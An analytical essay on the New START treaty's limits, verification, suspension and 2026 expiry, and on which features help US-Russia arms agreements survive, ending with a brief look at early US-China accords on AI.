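Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, four months after START I expired. The text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The limit of 800 kept either side from holding many empty launchers that it could fill quickly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

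New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried, whereas START I assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. An American submarine with 20 missiles, each carrying four warheads, added 20 to the total of deployed missiles and bombers, 80 to the total of warheads and 20 to the total of launchers. If the navy removed the missiles for an overhaul, only the 20 launchers counted.

A bomber counted as one delivery vehicle and one warhead, although it might be able to carry 16 to 20 weapons. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers. Inspectors would have found nothing to count, so the negotiators settled on an arbitrary figure.

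New START let a country meet the warhead limit by moving warheads from its missiles into storage, where the treaty did not limit them. That made the cuts easy to carry out but also easy to reverse.

To count actual warheads, inspectors had to look at individual missiles. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a Russian missile base, American inspectors could choose one missile and check its warhead count against Russia's declaration. The Russians could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors had to be able to count them. If Russia had overloaded one missile in ten, a year's ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile.

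The two governments exchanged full data on their forces within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and updated the database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the Votkinsk plant, where American monitors had once watched the gates under the INF Treaty. Satellites could then follow the missile to its base. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011 and the two had already exchanged more than 2,300 notifications.

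### The Senate's price

New START took eight months and a hard bargain over money to win Senate approval, whereas George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty had passed unanimously. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) describes how a group of senators led by Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, demanded a long-term plan and budget for building new missiles, submarines and bombers and for keeping old warheads usable. In November 2010 Obama's administration raised its planned spending on warheads, and on the laboratories and factories that support them, to about $85 billion over a decade. Obama also committed to modernising or replacing the missiles, submarines and bombers.

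Some Republicans worried that the treaty would restrict missile defence. Its preamble acknowledged a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, as Russia had wanted, but the treaty's only limit on defences was a ban on converting long-range missile launchers to hold interceptors, or interceptor launchers to hold long-range missiles. Military commanders supported ratification. General Kevin Chilton, head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that without the treaty Russia would face no constraints and the United States would have no insight into Russian forces, "the worst of both possible worlds".

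The Senate consented to the treaty on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. Thirteen Republicans voted in favour. Kyl voted against it but still got much of the spending he had asked for, which continued after the treaty expired. The agency that maintains the warheads now spends about $20 billion a year on weapons.

### From Obama to Biden

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. Obama wanted to cut forces by another third, but Putin turned down talks in 2013. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, when Trump was president.

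Trump kept New START through his first term without agreeing to extend it. In 2020 his administration tried to bring China into three-way negotiations, and China refused. Late that year he offered Russia a short extension if it accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The freeze would have included short-range weapons, which New START did not cover. Russia rejected the terms. It had little reason to make concessions that autumn, since Biden had said he would extend the treaty and might soon be president.

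Biden took office 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. On 3 February 2021 the two governments extended it for the full five years, without new conditions. Unlike a return to Open Skies, the extension did not require a new Senate vote, because the Senate had consented to the extension clause along with the rest of the treaty in 2010.

Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee later called the extension "naive". A shorter one might have given Biden some leverage over Russia, but Trump had just tried to use the deadline as leverage and got nothing. With two weeks left, Biden also had no time to negotiate anything better.

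### Russia suspends the treaty

Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. When Washington tried to resume them in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Moscow closed its sites to American inspectors. It complained that travel restrictions now denied its own inspectors equal access to American bases. The State Department concluded that Russia had misused a provision for temporarily exempting sites from inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

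The Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's body for such disputes, was due to meet in Egypt in November 2022, but Russia called the meeting off the day before. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* explains that the treaty's protocol required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date, so Russia's refusal to reschedule became a second violation. In early 2023 the State Department reported that it could not certify Russia's compliance.

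Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said Russia would not resume unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. Russia stopped the data exchanges and most notifications but promised to respect the numerical limits. It also kept sending launch notices under a separate 1988 agreement.

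The treaty let either country withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. In *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the US State Department called Russia's suspension "legally invalid" and said the treaty still bound Russia. The United States withheld much of its own data in return. For Moscow, suspension had an advantage over withdrawal because it kept American forces under a legal ceiling while ending American access to Russian bases.

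The access mattered because Russia was closer to its limit on warheads than to its limit on missiles and bombers, and satellites can count silos and submarines but cannot easily show how many warheads a missile carries. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, as of 1 March 2022 Russia had declared 1,474 warheads, only 76 short of the limit, and 526 deployed missiles and bombers, against a limit of 700.

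Russia seems to have mostly kept to the treaty's numerical limits. The State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it slightly at times. The department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had defended the treaty by arguing that the United States had never found Russia in breach of a numerical limit on nuclear weapons. That argument had to be qualified after the 2025 report, though a possible small excess is much less serious than Russia's refusal to allow inspections.

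### The offer to keep the limits

New START allowed a single extension of at most five years, and Biden and Putin used all five. A further extension would have required an amendment, which had to go through the same ratification process as the treaty itself, including a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A replacement treaty would have needed the same vote, and nobody was negotiating one.

The two presidents could still have promised to observe the limits after the treaty ended, as their predecessors did with the SALT I Interim Agreement. On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one year after its expiry if the United States did the same. He did not offer to restore inspections or data exchanges.

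Trump told a reporter that Putin's offer "sounds like a good idea to me". By January 2026 he was less interested, and told the *New York Times* that if the treaty expired, it expired, and he would make a better agreement. The United States never formally answered the offer, according to the Arms Control Association. On 5 February, the day the treaty ended, Trump called it a badly negotiated deal and said American experts should work on a new, modernised one.

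The same day, Axios reported that American and Russian officials had negotiated overnight about continuing to observe the limits. The Federation of American Scientists noted that neither president had approved the arrangement and that Axios had not said whether it included verification. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the American arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) described it as a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said she knew of no such agreement. If the agreement existed, its six months ended in August 2026 with no successor publicly announced.

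Lavrov told the Russian parliament later in February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. This was a unilateral political commitment that deployments by either country could end without notice.

### Was the treaty worth keeping?

Washington justified letting New START expire by calling it "obsolete" without China, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). China had between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 and more than 600 in 2026. Biden's Democratic administration had raised a similar concern in June 2024, when Pranay Vaddi, its senior adviser on arms control, said that the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing.

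How much China's nuclear buildup matters depends on what the United States needs its own nuclear weapons to do. If it wants to be able to destroy its adversaries' missiles before they are launched, each new Chinese silo adds to the number of warheads it needs, and a ceiling negotiated with Russia alone will eventually be too low. If it needs only enough surviving weapons to devastate any attacker, several hundred more Chinese warheads matter much less. American planning has long included strikes on enemy nuclear forces, which is why officials of both parties took the problem seriously.

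New START also left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. American officials have estimated that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000, while the United States has roughly 200. Two of the weapons Putin presented in 2018, the nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile, did not fit the treaty's categories either. The United States could raise such weapons in the consultative commission, but Russia had stopped attending. Russia's refusal to allow inspections gave critics their simplest argument. The House committee members who called the extension naive wrote that agreements which "cannot be enforced" do nothing for American security.

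Defenders of the treaty answered that ending it would not limit Chinese or short-range Russian weapons, and would remove the limit on the Russian weapons most able to destroy the United States. Both countries had also planned their modernisation programmes assuming that the other would stay near the treaty's limits. Without that assumption, each might plan for the worst and start a build-up neither wanted.

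The stored warheads make such a build-up possible without new missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800, although this would take much time and money. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, as each submarine returned to port. Bombers would be quickest, since crews could load hundreds of weapons within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds more to its bombers. If both countries loaded as many warheads as possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the federation considers this highly unlikely.

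The critics were right about the treaty's gaps and Russia's conduct, but these are better arguments for replacing the treaty than for refusing Putin's offer. The offer would have bound the United States for only one year, about as long as most American increases would have taken to prepare. It included no verification, but there was none after the treaty expired either.

Accepting Putin's offer to keep the limits for another year would have had some drawbacks. Congress had provided $62 million to begin reopening submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START. The work was allowed from March 2026, and a promise to keep the limits might have delayed it. Accepting would also have given Putin a diplomatic success while he was still fighting in Ukraine. It is less clear that these drawbacks outweighed the benefit of another year of limits on both sides.

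### Russia's other exits

Russia had also suspended the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, in 2007. The treaty, which Russia inherited from the Soviet Union, capped tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that Russia routinely violated it. One of Russia's complaints when it suspended the treaty was that NATO members would not ratify an updated version. They had refused to do so while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia formally left on 7 November 2023, and the United States and its NATO allies then suspended the treaty.

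Five days before that exit, Putin revoked Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He said this put Russia in the same position as the United States.

A 2000 agreement committed Russia and the United States to disposing of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium each, enough for thousands of warheads. Russia wanted both countries to burn the material in reactors, but Obama's administration decided that it would be cheaper to dilute and bury the American share. Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016. He objected to the new method and also demanded that the United States lift sanctions and reduce its forces in the newer NATO countries. He withdrew Russia from the agreement in October 2025, a month after offering to keep New START's limits.

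Russia suspended all three of these agreements under Putin and resumed none of them. Each suspension effectively ended the agreement, even when the formal exit came many years later. None followed a change of president in Washington, so this danger can't be measured by counting American handovers.

### Talks without a treaty

On the day New START expired, US European Command announced that the United States and Russia had agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue, which had stopped in late 2021. Such contacts can help prevent accidents and misunderstandings, but they do not limit weapons.

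No talks on a new treaty followed. The Federation of American Scientists links this to a change in Moscow's approach to arms control. During the Cold War, the two governments usually tried to keep nuclear negotiations separate from their other disputes. Russia now refuses to do so, and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said two days before the expiry that dialogue would need "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia. China has taken a similar position, suspending nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

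In June 2026 Ryabkov said that Moscow had noticed American signals of interest in discussing some nuclear questions, but that no dialogue was under way, Российская газета reported. On 28 September Peskov said that talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (quoted in DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

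The two governments also disagree about who should take part. Trump wants China included. Russia says that any wider agreement must also cover France and Britain, as American allies. All three countries refuse because their arsenals are much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, cites estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Russia has 4,400 usable warheads, the United States 3,700, China 620, France about 290 and Britain about 225.

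It is hard to see what ceiling China could accept. A limit equal to the American and Russian one would allow a huge Chinese build-up, while a limit near China's present total would permanently keep its arsenal smaller than theirs.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Before the meeting, Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). Vedomosti reported that he also did not rule out mutual inspections of the three arsenals. Xi called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons.

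Their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. In the two-sentence nuclear point, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration is a political commitment that sets no date for the dialogue, names no officials to conduct it and creates no consultative body.

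According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders announced no plans for arms control talks, and Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply. The declaration's best-known sentence dates from Reagan and Gorbachev's first summit in 1985. Biden and Putin repeated it in June 2021, as did all five permanent members of the UN Security Council in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. China's agreement to a three-way dialogue is newer and may prove more important, since China had refused to join Trump's talks in 2020. But it has agreed only to discuss risks and has not accepted any limit on its arsenal.

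The day after the summit, Ryabkov told Interfax, a Russian news agency, that the declaration might be a starting point but gave no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, either with the United States alone or with China included. He added that nuclear risks could not be separated from other military technology that affects strategic stability.

At the Doha Forum, an international conference in Qatar, an audience asked Lavrov whether Russia should return to expired agreements such as New START. Kommersant reported that he doubted this would be useful and said Russia first had to reassess the situation, including French plans to extend nuclear deterrence to other European countries.

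## Which features of agreements go with survival

The agreements that presidents made with Moscow on their own authority have lasted, while most of the treaties that needed approval from two thirds of the Senate have ended. The largest statistical study of American agreements, Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found the opposite tendency. It covered 7,966 agreements signed between 1982 and 2012, on subjects from postal services to extradition, and estimated that a typical executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of ending by 2012, compared with 15% for a comparable treaty.

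### Nyarko's 7,966 agreements

The State Department publishes a regular list of the treaties and other international agreements that it considers in force. Nyarko recorded when each agreement dropped off the list and counted that as its end. He then used a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. In its basic form, the risk that an agreement ends in year *t* is

*h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)*

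Here *h₀(t)* is the risk for an ordinary executive agreement of the same age, and *x* is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. If β is negative, treaties are less likely to end. Nyarko added similar terms for the president who signed, the subject, the partner country and the president's strength in the Senate, to compare agreements that were as similar as the data allowed.

Nyarko's explanation follows the political scientist Lisa Martin. A treaty takes a president more effort than an executive agreement, because he almost always needs votes from the other party. A president who makes that effort shows that he is serious, so foreign governments can trust the promise more. If this is right, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the president is weak in the Senate. Nyarko found that a treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27% of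 an executive agreement's under weak presidents (β = −1.315) and 31% under strong ones (β = −1.171). The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and he calls this evidence preliminary.

Arms control forms a tiny part of these data. Treaties made up 5% of all the agreements and 1% of those on defence. The hotline, the Incidents at Sea agreement and the ABM Treaty are too old to be included. Eight of the binding agreements with Moscow (five treaties and three executive agreements) were signed in Nyarko's period and took effect. Two of the treaties had ended by the end of 2012, and the United States was out of all five by 2026. All three executive agreements were still in force in 2026.

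These findings are compatible because an average over thousands of agreements can differ from the pattern in a small group of them, and few of the other executive agreements resemble a crisis hotline. But the arms control record alone does not show that Senate approval shortens an agreement's life.

### Duration and commitment

Two replies to Nyarko challenge his use of duration to measure how seriously a country takes its promise. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that he left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many international agreements have an end date from the start. For example, the United States sold surplus crops to Taiwan under four short agreements in a row, changing the goods and quantities each time. Each agreement ended, but the trade went on. She argues that counting them as four failures is like counting a patient as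 lost because his broken leg healed and he stopped visiting the hospital.

An end date can even make a promise more credible. In the 1962 coffee agreement, exporting countries divided the market by quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent division would have been very hard to negotiate, but they could all accept one that lasted a few years. Koremenos expects governments to choose fixed terms when they can't predict how the benefits of an agreement will shift. In her random sample of 234 agreements, 76 of which involved the United States, American executive agreements were far more likely than treaties both to involve this uncertainty and to have an end date. That could explain much of the gap Nyarko found.

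START I shows the problem. It ran its full fifteen years and both sides made the cuts it required, yet it drops off the State Department's list and so counts as an agreement that ended. Nyarko argues in defence that distrust may itself lead governments to choose a short term for an agreement. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, answers that nobody knows how often this happens or which side was distrusted.

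If efforts to limit long-range nuclear weapons are treated as one project, it lasted from 1972 to 2026 through a series of temporary agreements, with gaps. The longest gap began when Reagan dropped the SALT limits in 1986 and ended when START I took effect in 1994. On this view, the lack of a successor to New START in February 2026 mattered more than the treaty's expiry, which its negotiators had planned.

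Swaine adds that the State Department's list does not show why an agreement ended. The United States or its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. The list also still includes "zombie pacts" that no longer matter to anyone. The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War may be one of these.

Swaine also doubts that presidents choose the treaty form to impress foreign governments. He points out that American senators demanded treaties in the cases of SALT II and the Moscow Treaty, although scholars often attribute the demand to Moscow. Russia wanted the Moscow Treaty to be legally binding, but senators wanted a vote on it. If senators insist on voting when the stakes are high, the choice of a treaty reflects the importance of the subject at least as much as the president's resolve.

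### Nelson's arms control negotiations

Nelson's doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (2013), covers only arms control. She and a team of students coded 43 negotiations between 1945 and 2010 (one summary in the dissertation gives 42), of which 35 produced an agreement. She asked whether negotiators should settle for a narrow ceiling on weapons or hold out for broader terms with confidence-building measures, which make a rival's forces more predictable.

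Nelson scored each agreement from 0 to 7, with one point each for broad scope, verification, data exchange, review conferences, a system of warnings, lines of communication and any other confidence-building measure. Countries were less likely to withdraw from agreements that scored above 3. She concludes that narrow agreements are easier targets for withdrawal because they manage only one danger and adapt badly when circumstances change. Agreements with broader terms did not seem to take longer to negotiate.

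The finding rests on very few exits. When Nelson wrote, 24 of the 35 agreements were still in force. Only six had taken effect and then ended, and the United States had withdrawn from just one of those, the ABM Treaty. Three agreements scored 6 or 7, so a single withdrawal would have moved that group's rate by 33 percentage points. Nelson also acknowledges that nobody coded the cases a second time to check the students' judgements.

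Nelson credited the endurance of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe to its intrusive confidence-building measures, although Russia had already suspended it. Events since 2013 have weakened the case that such measures help treaties survive. Russia left the conventional forces treaty in 2023. The United States left Open Skies, which consists almost entirely of such measures. New START had inspections, data exchanges and thousands of notifications, and Russia stopped most of them without much hesitation. The INF Treaty is a less clear counterexample, because its inspections had ended eighteen years before the treaty did.

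Nelson's figures are more useful for understanding how governments choose the terms of an agreement. Nine of the ten purely nuclear agreements with data on legal status were legally binding, compared with three of the seven agreements that only provided transparency. Eight of the eleven nuclear agreements had a withdrawal clause and four had a final end date, while only one of the transparency agreements had a withdrawal clause and none had an end date. Governments that give up weapons evidently want the other side to make a binding commitment, but also want to be able to withdraw themselves.

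American law has the same effect, because a president needs approval from the Senate or Congress to limit the country's weapons but can set up a hotline alone. An agreement's content therefore largely determines its legal form, and may also determine whether it survives. If so, treaties with Moscow ended more often because they limited weapons, and the Senate's vote had little effect on whether they lasted.

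### Sixteen agreements compared

The table tests this explanation against the sixteen binding agreements between Washington and Moscow that took effect. It leaves out the Stockholm Document, which was a political commitment, and SALT II and START II, which never entered into force. A working-level owner is an office, crew or armed service whose routine work includes carrying out the agreement. The column on third countries shows whether American officials cited another country's weapons as a reason to leave an agreement or let it expire. A violation counts if it was serious and the parties had not settled it by the time the agreement ended or, for agreements still in force, by the end of 2026.

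| Agreement | Limits weapons | Fixed term | Working-level owner | Commission or yearly meeting | Third country | Unsettled violation | In force for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Limited Test Ban | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Accident Measures | No | No | No, uses the hotline | No | No | No | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
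| ABM Treaty | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prevention of Nuclear War | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Threshold Test Ban | Yes | No, renews itself | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| INF Treaty | Yes | No | Until 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Launch notifications | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
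| Dangerous Military Activities | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| START I | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open Skies | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Moscow Treaty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| New START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Sorting the sixteen by family gives a lopsided count.

| | In force for the US | Ended for the US |
|---|---|---|
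| Weapon limits | 2 | 6 |
| Communication or conduct agreements | 7 | 1 |

If family made no difference and chance alone decided which nine of the sixteen agreements survived, the communication and conduct agreements would include seven or more of the survivors in 232 of 11,440 possible combinations, or about 2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation treats the agreements as independent when they were linked. Nixon and Brezhnev signed several of them within two years, one treaty often depended on another, and the same president left both the INF Treaty and Open Skies.

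A worse difficulty is that sorting the agreements by legal form produces the same four numbers, with two of eight treaties and seven of eight executive agreements still in force. The two ways of sorting differ only on SALT I, an executive agreement that limited weapons, and Open Skies, a treaty that regulated conduct. Both ended, so the count cannot show whether content or form matters more.

Other evidence suggests that an agreement's content matters more than its form, though this is still a guess. The decision to limit weapons comes first, and the law then dictates the form. A president can leave an executive agreement at least as easily as a treaty, and Nyarko's much larger sample shows no sign that the treaty form itself makes agreements less likely to survive.

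The United States withdrew from only two of the weapon limits, the ABM and INF treaties. The other four had fixed terms, and all of them have either expired or been replaced by a successor. Nine of the twelve agreements without a fixed term are still in force. Much of the difference between the two families therefore comes from end dates, which governments attached only to limits on long-range weapons.

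Five of the nine agreements with a working-level owner are still in force, as are four of the seven without one, so having an owner is not associated with legal survival. START I, Open Skies and New START all had trained inspectors or aircrews, yet they no longer bind both countries. An owner probably matters more for whether an agreement continues to work. Crews keep the hotline usable by testing it every hour, but nobody has a similar duty under the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war.

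All seven agreements that ended had commissions and yearly meetings, compared with only four of the nine that survived. This is almost certainly misleading as evidence that these features do harm, because governments set up commissions where they expect disputes, and they expect disputes over weapons. The table cannot show whether the ABM Treaty would have ended sooner without its commission.

American officials cited third countries in three cases, and all three agreements ended. But those officials were looking for reasons to leave the treaty or let it lapse, so how these cases are coded depends partly on the outcome. Three agreements with unsettled violations also ended. A violation gives a president a good argument for leaving, but he may not want to use it. Reagan and George H. W. Bush stayed in the ABM Treaty during the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Obama stayed in the INF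 Treaty after finding Russia in breach.

### The test bans and Open Skies

The Limited and Threshold Test Ban treaties are the only two weapon limits still in force. Both allow the United States to do most of what its weapons laboratories have wanted. By contrast, the ABM Treaty blocked a national missile defence, and the INF Treaty blocked land-based missiles in Asia. This suggests that whether an agreement blocks a weapon the president wants may be a better guide to its survival than whether it limits weapons at all.

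The narrower question of whether an agreement blocks a weapon the president wants fits the cases better, partly because it is a better question and partly because it is easy to find such a weapon after a president has left an agreement. The explanation is useful mainly if it identifies the danger in advance, and its record on that is mixed. Reagan wanted to test missile defences in space, which the ABM Treaty forbade, but he stayed in the treaty while Congress controlled the funding. A conflict between a treaty and a wanted weapon may be close to necessary for an American withdrawal from a weapon limit, but it isn't sufficient.

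Open Skies doesn't fit even the revised test, because the United States withdrew from it although it blocked no American weapon. But most of its benefit went to America's allies, whereas launch notices help both the sender and the receiver. Whether both sides benefit substantially from an agreement may therefore be a better predictor of its survival.

That line is also harder to draw without knowing the outcome. George H. W. Bush's officials thought in 1992 that Open Skies served American interests, and Trump's officials thought in 2020 that it did not. The treaty had changed little, but satellites had improved, relations with Russia had collapsed, and Trump cared less than Bush had about what the allies wanted.

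### Secrets, repairs and the price of ratification

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a reason why weapon limits are so much harder to sustain. To trust a limit, each side has to see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack those forces. If verification requires more openness than a country can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would gain from having fewer weapons.

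Their argument is about whether countries reach agreements, but it also helps explain why some agreements last. A hotline reveals almost nothing about a country's forces, and a launch notice reveals only a time and the launch and impact areas. New START required much more openness because it let inspectors count warheads, though under covers. In August 2022, while the United States was arming Ukraine, Russia closed its bases to inspectors. Russia was presumably less willing to accept such openness by then, but it also wanted to punish the United States, and the two motives are hard to separate.

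The United States had the same problem in the INF dispute, because it could not prove its case in public without exposing its intelligence methods.

Agreements also need updating as technology and politics change, and here the legal form probably does matter. Governments upgraded the hotline and amended the Incidents at Sea agreement without asking the Senate. Clinton never submitted his 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty to the Senate because he expected to lose, and a second extension of New START would have needed another two-thirds vote. A treaty can build in some flexibility, as New START did by allowing one extension, which Biden used. Once that flexibility is used up, opponents who are too few to defeat a popular treaty can still block changes to it.

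Nelson counts amendment procedures and standing commissions among the provisions that help an agreement adapt. Flexibility also has a drawback, because a country that gives up weapons wants to know that its rival cannot easily reverse its own cuts. The INF Treaty was unusually good in this respect, since the missiles destroyed under it stayed destroyed after it ended. By contrast, New START let both countries store warheads that they can reload.

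Ratification also requires concessions from the president who signs the treaty. To get New START ratified, Obama agreed to spend more on nuclear weapons. Nyarko and Martin see such concessions as proof of commitment. But this one showed Obama's commitment, and it is hard to see why that should bind Trump. The extra spending that senators secured has outlasted the treaty.

Democratic presidents seem to have more trouble winning Senate approval for arms control treaties. Under Republican presidents, the Senate approved the ABM Treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Moscow Treaty with at most two votes against. Carter's SALT II never reached a vote, the Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban under Clinton, and 26 senators voted against Obama's New START. Senators may trust a president with a hawkish reputation not to concede too much. But Republican senators may just prefer to support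 Republican presidents, and some of the treaties were more contentious than others. A complete ban on tests was far more contentious than a 150-kiloton ceiling that both countries had observed for years.

### Treaty sceptics and two presidents

Politics in Washington, rather than the agreements themselves, may explain some of the pattern. Republican presidents made all three withdrawals, but they also signed fifteen of the nineteen agreements with Moscow, so party alone explains little. The influence of conservative senators who distrust binding limits on American forces is a more likely explanation. After the Cold War, they helped to defeat the comprehensive test ban, threatened Clinton's ABM amendments and demanded more in return for approving New START.

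These senators have less direct influence over withdrawal, because presidents do not ask the Senate before leaving an agreement. Their opposition mainly prevents presidents from repairing, replacing or rejoining agreements, and Biden's trouble with Open Skies is the clearest example. A strong group of sceptics also reduces the resistance in Congress to a president who wants to leave, although it is hard to know how much this influenced Bush or Trump, who both had other reasons.

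The evidence on withdrawal is thin, because the United States withdrew from only three of the sixteen agreements. Between them, the agreements went through 108 presidential handovers while they were in force or awaiting ratification. The United States withdrew from one communication or conduct agreement in 66 handovers and from two weapon limits in 42. A weapon limit was therefore very likely to survive any single handover. But if the rate stayed at two in 42, a weapon limit would have about a 39% chance of an American withdrawal over ten handovers.

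The assumption of a steady risk is doubtful, because all three withdrawals happened under George W. Bush and Donald Trump. If the Supreme Court had let Florida's recount continue in 2000, or if about 80,000 votes in three states had gone the other way in 2016, the table might be quite different. We can't tell from the record whether presidents' treatment of arms control has changed lastingly or whether these two presidents just happened to dislike it. New START's expiry under Trump is little evidence for either view, because any successor treaty would have needed Russia's agreement and 67 votes in the Senate.

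Looking only at changes of US president also leaves out what Russia does, including Putin's treaty suspensions and the missile that broke the INF Treaty. An agreement designed to survive American elections could still fail because the Russian president no longer sees a use for it.

Finally, counting every agreement still in force as a survivor is generous. The last confirmed meeting under the Incidents at Sea agreement was in 2021, and the last official assurances about launch notices date from 2023. There is little public evidence that the yearly commission on dangerous military activities still meets. If survival required proof that an agreement was working in 2026, some of the seven surviving communication and conduct agreements would no longer count, and the difference in survival between this group and weapon limits would be smaller.

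### Whether a lasting agreement is a good one

Critics of arms control object to the question itself, because an agreement that prevents a country from defending itself does more harm the longer it lasts. The officials who celebrated the end of the ABM Treaty believed that it had survived about ten years too long. Supporters of leaving the INF Treaty could say that each year after 2014 gave Russia another year to build banned missiles while the United States complied. Survival can also be a sign that an agreement is weak. Nelson found that 12 of the 35 agreements had been violated, and most of those 12 survived. One was the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, whose signatories promised to respect each other's sovereignty and refrain from using force. Nelson codes the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan four years later as a violation, but the Act remained in place.

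Koremenos argues that a government may accept a permanent treaty because its terms are too vague to require much. Her example is the convention against racial discrimination, which she thinks required less of the United States than the temporary coffee agreements did.

Critics are right that duration is a poor measure of an agreement's value. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years and removed an entire class of missiles from Europe for most of that time. The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War has lasted 53 years, but it is hard to name anything either country would have done differently without it. Survival still matters, because a hotline is useless if a new president can't count on its being there, and a country that has destroyed its missiles needs the other side's promise to outlast the leader who made it. How much survival matters depends on what the agreement is for, which a count of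 surviving agreements doesn't show.

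## What the record suggests for AI accords

The United States and China have begun to make agreements about artificial intelligence (AI), and the next president will have to decide whether to keep them. So far the agreements are brief and not legally binding, and they do not limit what either country can build.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office nine weeks later. Trump does not appear to have repeated or rejected the statement, so it has technically survived one handover. The first official AI talks between the two governments, held in Geneva in May 2024, did less well, as no second round followed before Biden left.

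### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026, this time alongside trade negotiations. Their teams discussed AI during economic consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

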